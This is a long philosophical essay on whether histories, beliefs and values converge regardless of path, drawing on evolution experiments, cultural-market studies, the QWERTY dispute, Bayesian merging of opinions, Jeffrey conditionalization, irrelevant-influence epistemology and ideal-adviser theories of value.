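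It is harder to tell how often convergence happens in nature, because biologists notice the lineages that converged but seldom know how many others could have. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals. If six lineages had faced the conditions that favour sabre teeth, evolving them would be the usual result, but if five hundred had, the chance would be about 1%. Many animals, such as elephants and the platypus, also have no counterpart elsewhere. Losos, quoted in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, thinks collecting more examples of either kind isn't useful, and that biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

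### Parallel social worlds

Researchers can't freeze a society and restart it, but they can randomly divide similar people into groups that don't communicate and see whether the groups reach the same outcome. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with more than 14,000 visitors to a website, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

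Popular songs were more popular in the eight worlds than among people choosing independently, and which songs became popular varied from world to world. "Lockdown," by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made earlier choices more conspicuous, success became more unequal and less predictable. Still, the songs that independent listeners liked most rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well, so early luck mattered most for the many songs in between.

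Macy and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. In two experiments, 4,581 Democrats and Republicans were asked about issues on which the parties had no familiar positions. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more inclined to agree. Large partisan divisions developed in those worlds, but a view that Democrats favoured in one world was often favoured by Republicans in another. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might have attributed its divisions to the parties' deeper values, and could have explained the opposite result just as plausibly.

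Both experiments stopped after a limited number of people had taken part, so they don't show whether the early accidents would have lasted. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt (2019) argues that such accidents usually don't last when one option is better. He reanalysed earlier experiments in which the inferior options had started with a large advantage, and found that the better ones gained ground in each. He then ran a new experiment with enough participants to let each trial settle, and the better option eventually became dominant in every trial.

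A small calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose 70% of people would choose option A over option B if they judged for themselves, but only half of all people do so, and the rest pick whichever option is ahead. If B is ahead, A attracts only 35% of newcomers (70% of one half), so B tends to stay ahead. If three-quarters of people judge for themselves, A attracts 52.5% of newcomers even while it is behind, so it will eventually overtake B and then attract 77.5%.

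But A may take a long time to overtake B. If B leads by 900 choices to 100, A gains an average of 0.05 choices on B with each newcomer, so it needs about 16,000 newcomers to catch up. Each world in the music experiment had only about 700 visitors, too few to reveal such a slow correction.

Van de Rijt's finding is therefore consistent with the others. His argument requires enough people to recognise the better option on their own, and enough time for their choices to add up. It gives less reason to expect correction for the songs in the middle of the range, which listeners liked about equally. Whether to expect correction on the political issues is even less clear, because people who adopt a view because their party holds it may have no independent opinion that would lead them to change it.

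### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard, from the 1870s, is the standard example of a single history that might have gone differently. Puffert recounts the case that the economist Paul David made in 1985. The layout was designed partly to stop the keys jamming on an early typewriter that soon went out of use. QWERTY still had rivals when schools and manuals began to teach eight-finger touch typing, and they happened to teach it first for QWERTY. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. August Dvorak introduced a keyboard designed for speed in the 1930s, too late to displace QWERTY.

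Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reject this account, mainly disputing the claim that Dvorak's keyboard is much better than QWERTY. They traced most of the evidence for that claim to Dvorak himself. As a naval officer, he had supervised an often-cited US Navy study, which they consider rigged in his favour. Other studies found little or no advantage. Puffert reports that the ergonomic research Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2% to 6%, while the ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

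The size of Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY matters much more for whether adopting QWERTY was a mistake than for whether the world could have ended up with a different keyboard. If two layouts are almost equally good, typists have little reason to prefer either, and an accident can more easily determine which one wins. So even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about Dvorak, QWERTY's victory may still have been path-dependent.

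They keep these questions apart with a distinction between three degrees of path-dependence:

- *First-degree*: an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who starts parting his hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- *Second-degree*: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, and changing it now would cost more than it is worth.
- *Third-degree*: the result is worse than an alternative that people could feasibly have recognised and achieved. Liebowitz and Margolis call such a result remediable.

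They count path-dependence as a market failure only if it is remediable, and they doubt that anyone has found such a case in private markets. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a version of Arthur's model where everyone has the same preferences. The first user gets 10 from technique A and 4 from B. Every ten adopters add 1 to the value of A and 3 to the value of B. Left to themselves, people all choose A, although after a hundred adoptions B would be worth 34 and A only 20.

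Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody could profit from changing this. If a firm owned B, it could pay early users to choose it. Payments would start at a little over 6 for the first user and shrink to nothing by about the twentieth, totaling roughly 63. B would then attract users without help, and the firm could recover its money by charging them. Puffert objects that this depends on somebody knowing how the payoffs will develop, and early users of a new technology often don't.

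Videocassettes offer evidence for both sides of the argument. Sony's Betamax had a two-year head start, but VHS overtook it, so the early lead did not produce lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis credit VHS's longer playing time, since an early Betamax cassette could not hold a film or a football game. Puffert, however, cites research by Cusumano and colleagues in which manufacturers and distributors increasingly supported VHS because they saw others doing so. A real advantage and a self-reinforcing lead can work together, and we can't tell from the final sales figures how much each contributed.

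A better candidate for remediable path-dependence is the small coal wagon that British railways kept using until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The wagons disappeared after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Puffert thinks this may meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, unless changing the rules earlier would have cost more than it saved, which Scott did not examine.

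The keyboard dispute has a more ordinary gap in its evidence. David showed that independent schools taught touch typing on QWERTY machines. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that makers of other keyboards could have offered training with their typewriters, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that the makers did. If old catalogues and contracts showed that such training was common, David's explanation would lose its most important step. Historians can therefore check whether the mechanism David proposed existed, even though they can't rerun the competition.

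They can also look for alternatives that nearly happened. The case that railway gauge was contingent rests partly on Stephenson's years at one group of mines and partly on a competing proposal. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which became the model for many early lines, proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. They could have won the contract, and Puffert can say what would probably have followed.

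Comparing different regions is also something like rerunning history. North America had six widely used railway gauges by the 1870s and soon converted to one, whereas Australia and Argentina still have three each. Wherever a region has settled on a common gauge, it has been one of the earliest. These comparisons support Puffert's view that early choices last, but the regions aren't independent cases. Engineers in one country knew what others had built, so two countries may have the same gauge because one copied the other.

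### Evidence about values

Each of these methods has a different weakness when the outcome is a set of values. The bacterial experiments give the clearest proof that an endpoint needed a particular past, because the researchers could go back to points before and after the crucial mutations. But natural selection produced the convergence in these experiments, and Blount, Lenski and Losos say it "has no clear analog in human history". Something else, such as shared circumstances or good arguments, would have to lead societies or people with different pasts to the same values. The descendants of 12 clones became similarly good at living on maltose, but that is no evidence that such an influence exists.

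Parallel worlds can test human opinions directly, and the partisan experiment shows that an apparently principled division may begin by accident. It doesn't show that the participants would keep those opinions after thinking about them for a year and hearing the best case for the other side. A longer experiment could keep groups separate and give them the same moral arguments in different orders. If the groups still disagreed, that would be strong evidence that the order mattered for them. If they agreed, the cause might be the arguments or the upbringing they shared before the experiment. Because random assignment makes the groups alike at the outset, such a study could reveal little about people who begin with very different values.

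Historical cases cover the long periods and deep differences that experiments leave out, but market forces are also least likely to correct bad outcomes in these cases. Liebowitz and Margolis say that their argument can't be presumed to hold for religion, government or slavery. People who would benefit from a better government generally can't buy out a despot, and nobody asked slaves for their consent. A bad institution could therefore last much longer than a bad keyboard layout, and its end, as with the abolition of slavery, needs an explanation other than market forces.

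It is also hard to say whether the surviving values are better or worse. Both sides of the QWERTY dispute accept typing speed as a relevant test, and they can measure it without agreeing on which keyboard should have won. But two societies with different values may each look better by its own standards. If their histories also gave them those standards, an observer can establish that they took different paths without knowing which of them, if either, went wrong.

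## Do a person's beliefs depend on the order in which evidence arrives?

Someone who follows the standard rule for revising probabilities ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. In practice, the order often does affect people's conclusions, because what they already believe affects how closely they examine new evidence.

The standard rule for revising beliefs is *Bayesian updating*. When a person learns a fact, her new probability for any claim is the probability she previously gave that claim on the supposition that the fact was true. Suppose a doctor sees a patient from a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a disease. A blood test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. A scan is negative for 20% of people with the disease and 80% of people without it, whatever their blood test showed. The patient has a positive blood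 test and a negative scan.

| Results known | People with the disease | People without it | Chance that the patient has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Positive blood test | 180 | 240 | 42.9% |
| Negative scan | 40 | 640 | 5.9% |
| Both | 36 | 192 | 15.8% |

Each result rules out everyone who would have got a different one, so the same 228 people remain whichever result the doctor uses first. The order strongly affects her opinion after the first result, but not after both.

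Her starting estimate still matters. If 600 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same two results would leave a 53% chance that the patient had it. So two doctors who disagree about how common the disease is will also disagree about how likely the patient is to have it, even if they have read the same file.

### When opinions merge

More evidence can make such differences negligible. Suppose Ann and Ben know that a coin lands heads either 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Ann thinks the chance that it favours heads is 90%, and Ben thinks it is 10%. Each head multiplies their odds that it favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the coin does favour heads, a typical series of tosses changes their opinions as follows.

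| Tosses | Heads | Ann's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 6 | 95.3% | 20% |
| 50 | 30 | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 60 | 99.997% | 99.7% |

Ann's odds stay 81 times Ben's, but once both are in the hundreds or thousands to one, the two probabilities differ little.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose Ann gives a probability above zero to every event that Ben does, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Then, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, Ben must give a probability of one to their opinions merging if they watch the same data forever. Opinions merge when the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, Ann must give merging a probability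 of one too.

The theorem doesn't require their initial opinions to be similar. If Ben had initially put the chance that the coin favours heads at one in a million, he would typically need about 175 tosses to think it more likely than not. If he had put it at zero, no number of tosses would change his mind, because zero multiplied by 1.5 is still zero.

Suppose Ann is certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Ben is certain that the figure is 40%. They will disagree about the next toss no matter how many tosses they see. Both regard every finite series of heads and tails as possible, but they fail the condition because it also covers events that depend on infinitely many tosses. Ann is certain that the share of heads will approach 60%, and Ben gives that no chance.

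They could also bet £1 on every toss, with Ann taking heads and Ben taking tails. Each would expect to gain 20p a toss and be certain of making money in the long run. *The role of absolute continuity in "merging of opinions" and "rational learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1999) constructs such bets from any lasting disagreement. People whose opinions never merge must therefore disagree about what is possible, not just what is likely.

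*Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that people can still come to agree about the near future without meeting the condition. Suppose Ben starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, his probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same rule as in the Pólya urn. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it is 59.8%, almost the same as Ann's 60%. But they still disagree completely about the infinite future, because Ann is certain that the share of heads will approach exactly 60%, while Ben, who spreads his probability evenly over infinitely many biases, gives that outcome zero probability.

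People whose beliefs merge can also be wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben start with their original opinions, but the coin is fair, a possibility neither of them considered. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal again and again, and each time Ann will be back at 90% and Ben at 10%. In between, both will sometimes be almost certain of the same false answer.

### Uncertain evidence

Bayesian updating assumes that a person becomes certain of what she learns, but a glimpse or a rumour may only make something more likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes the probability of a claim E, the new probability of any other claim F is

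P_new(F) = P(F | E) × P_new(E) + P(F | not E) × P_new(not E).

P(F | E) is the probability of F given that E is true, and the experience does not change it. If E becomes certain, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary Bayesian updating.

Suppose a host wonders whether two sisters, Ella and Fay, came to her party. She thinks each had an even chance of coming, and that they probably both came or both stayed at home. She then glimpses someone who looks like Ella, which raises her probability that Ella came (E) to 0.8. Later, a guest tells her that he thinks Fay stayed at home, which lowers her probability that Fay came (F) to 0.3. The table applies Jeffrey's rule to these changes, then to the same changes in the reverse order.

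| Step | Both came | Only Ella | Only Fay | Neither | Ella came | Fay came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set Ella to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Then set Fay to 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Start again and set Fay to 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Then set Ella to 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

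The host ends with probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.30 in one order and 0.80 and 0.52 in the other. Several philosophers have concluded that Jeffrey's rule is defective.

The usual reply is that the two sequences don't represent the same evidence. If the host glimpses Ella first, her probability that Fay came rises to 0.68, and the guest's report must then divide Fay's odds by about 5 to bring that probability down to 0.3. If she hears the report first, it only has to divide Fay's odds by 2.3. The glimpse multiplies Ella's odds by 4 if it comes first and by 6.5 if it comes second. So the sequence that starts with the report has a weaker report and a clearer glimpse.

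In 1978 Hartry Field showed that the order stops mattering if we describe each experience by how much it multiplies the odds, rather than by the resulting probability. Suppose the glimpse always multiplies Ella's odds by 4 and the report always multiplies Fay's by 3/7. The host then ends with probabilities of about 0.71 for Ella and 0.48 for Fay in either order. Lange (2000) defends the rule in a similar way in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* According to the summary in Cassell's *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019), Lange argues that if reversing two updates changes the result, it doesn't reverse the experiences behind them.

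Order-independence depends on how strength is measured. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, points out that Jeffrey made a subtle error when he tried to secure it with ratios of new to old probabilities. Jeffrey found a remedy but never discussed it in print. The host's case shows why such ratios need adjusting. When the report comes first, it multiplies the probability that Fay came by 0.6 and the probability that she didn't by 1.4. Applying those ratios after the glimpse would give 0.41 and 0.45, which don't add up to 1.

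This reply works if an experience has the same strength whenever it comes, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. For example, a host who had already heard that the sisters were at home might look harder at the figure across the room and notice that it was too tall to be Ella.

### How early beliefs affect later evidence

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly considers people who look harder at unwelcome evidence. He begins with a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same mixture of studies to people who disagreed about whether capital punishment deters murder. Some of the studies suggested that it does and some that it doesn't, and each side became more confident of its original view. Kelly regarded this effect, *belief polarisation*, as well confirmed when he wrote, but his main question is whether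 people who respond in this way could be reasonable.

People would be unreasonable if they simply dismissed whatever contradicted their beliefs. Suppose someone with no opinion consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree. If he believes the first and rejects the second's testimony as misleading, his view depends on which one he consulted first. Kelly thinks this violates a principle that he and many others accept: if two people have the same total evidence, the order in which they acquired it makes no difference to what it is reasonable for them to believe.

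Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it reasonable to give more credit to studies that agree with a well-supported belief. Kelly objects that this also makes the order of evidence matter, since whichever evidence came first would reduce the weight of the rest.

A person can use prior beliefs to judge a source without running into Kelly's objection. Suppose each authority has an 80% chance of being reliable, and so always right, and otherwise is right half the time. If the first supports a claim that had a 50% chance of being true, the claim's probability rises to 90%. If the second then contradicts the first, a Bayesian returns to 50%, and her probability that each authority is reliable falls to 44%. She trusts the second authority less for contradicting what she believed, but she lowers her trust in the first by the same amount, whereas the dogmatist lowers his trust only in the second.

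Kelly argues that the people in the experiments weren't dogmatists of this kind. They paid more attention to studies they disliked, and often found real faults in them. They were also more likely to look for other explanations of unwelcome results. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence may accept that the death penalty is the reason, while a sceptic considers what else differs between the two states. If she finds a plausible alternative, she has good reason to give the figures less weight.

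Suppose two studies reach opposite conclusions, and each has a flaw that only a careful reader would notice. A person who reads the favourable study first accepts it, then examines the unfavourable one closely and finds its flaw. Someone who reads them in the other order finds only the flaw in the favourable study. The two readers reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and each can give a good reason.

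Kelly doesn't think this violates his principle, because the two readers no longer have the same total evidence. They share the data, which he calls evidence in the narrow sense. But evidence in the broad sense includes everything a person is aware of that affects what she is justified in believing, such as flaws she has found and alternative explanations she has thought of. Reading in a different order led the two to find different flaws and explanations. If they told each other what they had found, that difference would disappear, and they would have much less reason to disagree.

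A reasonable person's beliefs can be path-dependent even if she never gives any evidence the wrong weight. Kelly is more concerned that her evidence tends to favour whatever she believed first than that she could easily have ended up with different evidence. He compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold only from someone who passes on the bad news and withholds the good. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn that your informant has been withholding good news, but not to remain as confident afterwards.

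Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in their long-held beliefs, especially those they first accepted for poor reasons. A person may now have much better arguments for a belief she learned from her parents. But she may have those arguments, and lack equally good ones against it, partly because she has spent years defending the belief.

### Beliefs that depend on where one studied

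The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about his own education. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between *analytic* truths, which are true by virtue of meaning, and *synthetic* truths, which also depend on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard, and that having gone to Oxford was no reason to think it sound.

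Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls something an irrelevant influence on a belief if it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Every belief has some such influence, so giving up all the affected beliefs would leave almost nothing. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good arguments could count himself lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova replies that someone who learns he was hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine can't dismiss the news that way.

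Roger White thinks the worry is really about disagreement. According to Vavova, White's *You just believe that because* (2010) argues that Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion. Even if Harvard had no graduate students, he should still be troubled if he had good reason to think they would have disagreed with him. White also doubts that we must always have independent grounds for trusting our reasoning. Nobody has independent grounds for ruling out that all their experience is an illusion, so this requirement would leave us unable to trust any of our beliefs.

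Vavova answers that unreliable influences can be a problem even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire population, learning this should lower their confidence in their beliefs, even though they all agree. Disagreement and irrelevant influences can both be evidence of error, but she doesn't think one reduces to the other.

In *Permission to Believe*, Miriam Schoenfield (2014) defends *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. She argues that it can because people may have different reasonable standards for weighing evidence. One person might give more weight to simplicity and another to explanatory power. For example, a woman from a religious community might learn that she would have become an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere with the same evidence. If both upbringings would have given her reasonable standards,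 Schoenfield thinks the woman needn't become much less confident in her religious beliefs.

Schoenfield argues that the woman has no reason to fear that her belief is irrational, since either upbringing would have led her to a rational one. She might fear that it is false. But if that fear were enough to require giving up the belief, she would have to do so whenever reasonable people could reach different conclusions, even without any irrelevant influence, and there would be no permissive cases. Schoenfield therefore rejects the requirement, though someone who finds it convincing could equally reject permissivism instead.

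Critics object that permissivism makes the choice of belief arbitrary. They say that if either conclusion is reasonable, a person might as well take a pill that gives her one of them at random. Schoenfield replies that the person won't think the pill is as good as her own standards, because she thinks those standards are more likely to lead her to the truth. Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that this reply fails. The reply does seem to move the problem from the belief to the standards, since a different upbringing would have left her equally confident in different standards. Schoenfield accepts that permissivists can't justify their standards independently, but says that nobody else can either, including people who think only one set of standards is reasonable.

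Even if permissivism is true, it may not help Cohen. Vavova reports that Schoenfield thinks Cohen's Oxford education may have led him to reason in ways that conflict with his own standards.

Vavova proposes that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think she is mistaken. Vavova imagines an experiment in which people read data about whether pet therapy helps elderly patients. Half of them have first seen subliminal images that make them misread the data, and nobody knows which half they were in. A participant can't argue that she must have been in the unaffected half because the therapy works and she believes it does. She has learned that there is a 50% chance her judgment was distorted, which is very different from knowing only that distortion is possible.

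This gives Cohen reason to worry if he considers Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. If there is a correct answer about the distinction, one group is wrong, and he can't use the arguments he learned at Oxford to show that it's the Harvard group. He would have less reason to worry if he knew that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic and that their students tended to copy them.

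The proposal doesn't require White's general scepticism, because a person doesn't have to revise a belief just because she lacks independent support for it. But it gives no guidance about a belief on which all her others rest, since she would have nothing left to judge it by. Her most basic commitments may therefore be the hardest to correct this way, even if her upbringing did much to produce them.

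### From facts to values

Ann and Ben come to agree because they watch the same coin and know how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. It is less clear what evidence could bring people to agree about values in the same way. Kelly notes an old hope that better social science would settle disputes like the one over the death penalty. Polarisation is one obstacle. Another is that even if two people agreed on exactly how many murders executions prevent, one might still think that the state should never kill a prisoner, and the other that it should if this saves enough lives.

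Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes, may reply that careful moral judgments are evidence about those truths. People who began with different values could then converge by considering the same cases and arguments, if they weighed them similarly. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. They can still expect people with similar enough psychologies to converge, but they need a different explanation from the one for the coin.

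The same dispute affects what Cohen's discovery would mean if it were about a value. In concluding that Cohen should be less confident, Vavova assumes that there is a fact about the analytic–synthetic distinction that Oxford or Harvard could have got wrong. If there is no such fact about whether the state may kill a prisoner, learning that a different upbringing would have changed her mind does not show someone that she may be mistaken. She would still have to decide whether it matters to her that she could so easily have cared about something else.

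## Does one person's reflection on values have a single endpoint?

People can want the wrong things by their own standards, even if there are no moral facts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't realise that it is a robot with no feelings. He also imagines Betty, who is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and who would drop it if she noticed this. Both seem to be making a mistake, and a natural explanation is that they would want something else if they knew more.

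Several philosophers have based theories of value on what better-informed people would want or approve of. John Stuart Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it, meaning an impartial person who knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. Firth's observer is the same for everyone, but later theories use a better-informed version of each person. Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) said that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. The reference to her actual self matters because a fully informed person doesn't need a map, but would want her actual self to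 have one if she were lost.

These are *full-information* or *ideal-adviser* theories. On these theories, a person's informed desire for something makes it good for her, and is not merely a sign that it is good. Carlsmith includes this claim in his definition of *idealising subjectivism*, the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure.

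Such a theory needs a single endpoint because it holds that the procedure's result determines what Betty should value. If two equally good versions of the procedure disagree, neither is wrong, because there is no further fact for them to get right, as there is when two clocks disagree about the time. The theory then gives Betty either two answers or none.

The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that these theories have no good reason to idealise anyone. We replace a watch's flat battery because the watch may show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, it couldn't be wrong, and we would have no such reason to replace the battery. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the point of idealising is to give people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, testers might clean her palate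 between flavours and vary the order, in case toothpaste spoils the first one. They can do this without any opinion about which flavour she ought to like best.

The ice-cream test works because one spoonful has no lasting effect on how the next one tastes. If a week of eating pistachio permanently changed how much she liked lemon, varying the order would show that her preferences depended on it but wouldn't remove that dependence. Whether ideal-adviser theories can have a single endpoint depends largely on whether experiencing one way of life permanently changes how a person evaluates others.

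### What the procedure has to specify

Telling someone to find out what she would want if fully informed leaves open which facts to learn, in what order, how vividly to picture them and when to stop.

Brandt restricted the facts to those supported by the science and public evidence of the person's time. Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. For example, before anyone had evidence that smoking causes cancer, a man's wish to smoke might have passed Brandt's procedure even though smoking was killing him. Including every fact avoids this problem but requires an adviser who knows far more than any human being.

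David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) raises a separate difficulty about vividness. Different ways of representing the same facts may affect a person's desires differently. A photograph of one sick child might move a donor to pay for that child's operation, while a chart of child deaths might persuade her to fund vaccinations instead. Both can be accurate, and making the photograph sharper or the chart more detailed doesn't settle which she should respond to.

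Some experiences change people's values without giving them any false beliefs. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her process of reflection includes reading the novel, she will finish it believing she has discovered something important. To exclude it, somebody has to decide that reading it would be closer to brainwashing than to learning.

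One possible test is whether the same method could have convinced her of anything. But Carlsmith notes that people also become attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, and few would dismiss those attachments as brainwashing. The test would also fail to catch the novel if its content is what persuades her.

In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor distinguishes a person's reflection *environment*, which is the set of options available to her, from her *strategy* for using them. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser. There, a person could run simulated copies of herself, have some read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer before the blog *LessWrong* and others afterwards, and see what each copy came to value. She would decide when to stop, or let a copy she trusted decide.

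Even the retreat could affect the result. Years alone might make her lonely, but any companions would influence her. Someone who might have devoted her life to ending poverty may feel less driven to while the outside world is paused. Without competition for status, she might think more honestly, or adopt values she could never live by outside.

Running copies of her that read in different orders does at least test whether the order matters. If they all agree, she has some evidence that it didn't. If they disagree, she has to decide how to interpret their reports, and her decision may depend on which report she reads first.

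### Lives that are hard to compare

An adviser choosing between two lives has to know what each would be like. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that descriptions of the lives may not be enough, because some experiences can only be understood by having them. He therefore considers an adviser who lives each of a person's possible lives, and describes two ways this could work.

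In the *serial* model, she lives the lives one after another and remembers them, so her memories change the later lives. Someone who remembers forty years in a modern city can't find out what it is like to spend a lifetime in a remote religious village and know nothing else. If she lives in the village first, she may experience the city as an exile would. Even ten lives can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and the theory has no rule for choosing one.

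The *amnesia* model removes this interference. The adviser forgets each life before starting the next, then recovers all her memories at the end. But she must still compare the lives, and she may have used incompatible standards when she loved the village and when she loved the city. If her judgment of them changes after she recovers her memories, the theory needs a way to decide which judgment counts. Sobel also suggests that so much experience might drive her mad, or make an ordinary human life look so limited that she would rather her former self were dead.

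Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* shows how this problem can arise in a single choice. Suppose that if you marry, you will prefer being married, and if you stay single, you will prefer being single. Either choice will look right afterwards. Now suppose instead that marrying would raise your standards so high that your marriage fell short and you wished you had stayed single. If you stayed single, your standards would be lower and you would wish you were married. Either choice would then look wrong afterwards. In both cases, the standard for comparing the two lives depends on which one you lead.

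Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a further doubt about whether the person should care what her adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the case of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the woman has none, the advice may mean nothing to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

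Rosati also argues that the idea of the adviser may be incoherent. A person can try both liquorice and peach ice cream without changing personality, but appreciating a life of sympathy and appreciating a life of determined insensitivity might require different personalities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin doubts that Rosati proves such a person impossible, and thinks Rosati mainly shows that one is hard to imagine.

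Some of these objections are too strict about what the adviser must know or be able to do. She doesn't need to live a life of constant pain to know that it would be worse for her than the same life without the pain. Her advice could still be useful if she made occasional mistakes or couldn't rank lives that are nearly equal. This reply is weaker against Bykvist's examples, where she could know everything about both lives and still not know whose standards to apply.

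Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. An adviser restricted in this way would not have to combine the memories of a thousand lives, and she would remain recognisably the same person. The restriction therefore avoids much of Sobel's case against both models.

But it doesn't guarantee a single endpoint. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to become a nun or a soldier by spending a year in a convent and a year in the army. The order may matter, because discipline learned in one place may change how she responds to the other. Each experience may also influence her more than it would if it were one of thousands. The theory still needs a rule for which years she spends where, and a reason why two are enough.

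Another restriction would allow only changes that the person herself would welcome. Rosati complained that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motivations. An unsympathetic woman who wishes she were kinder might then have reason to listen to a kinder adviser. But if she also admires toughness, her ideals may not determine which adviser to choose.

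### Order effects in moral judgment

Experiments can show whether the order in which people consider cases affects their moral judgments, at least over a few minutes. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some scenarios involved a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one person or pushed one person into its path. Others concerned the difference between doing harm and allowing it, or whether luck affects how much blame someone deserves.

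The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. For example, people who considered the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two trolley cases alike. The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed related general principles, such as that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect even when it would be impermissible to use the same harm as a means.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects among philosophers. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it before the study.

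These experiments are strong evidence that training alone doesn't make people's judgments independent of order. The effect on principles is the more worrying result for long reflection, since someone might use a principle she accepted partly by accident to decide many later cases. But a difference between two groups' averages doesn't mean that order determines most people's views. If 60% of people accepted a principle after one order and 50% after the other, the order might have affected only one person in ten.

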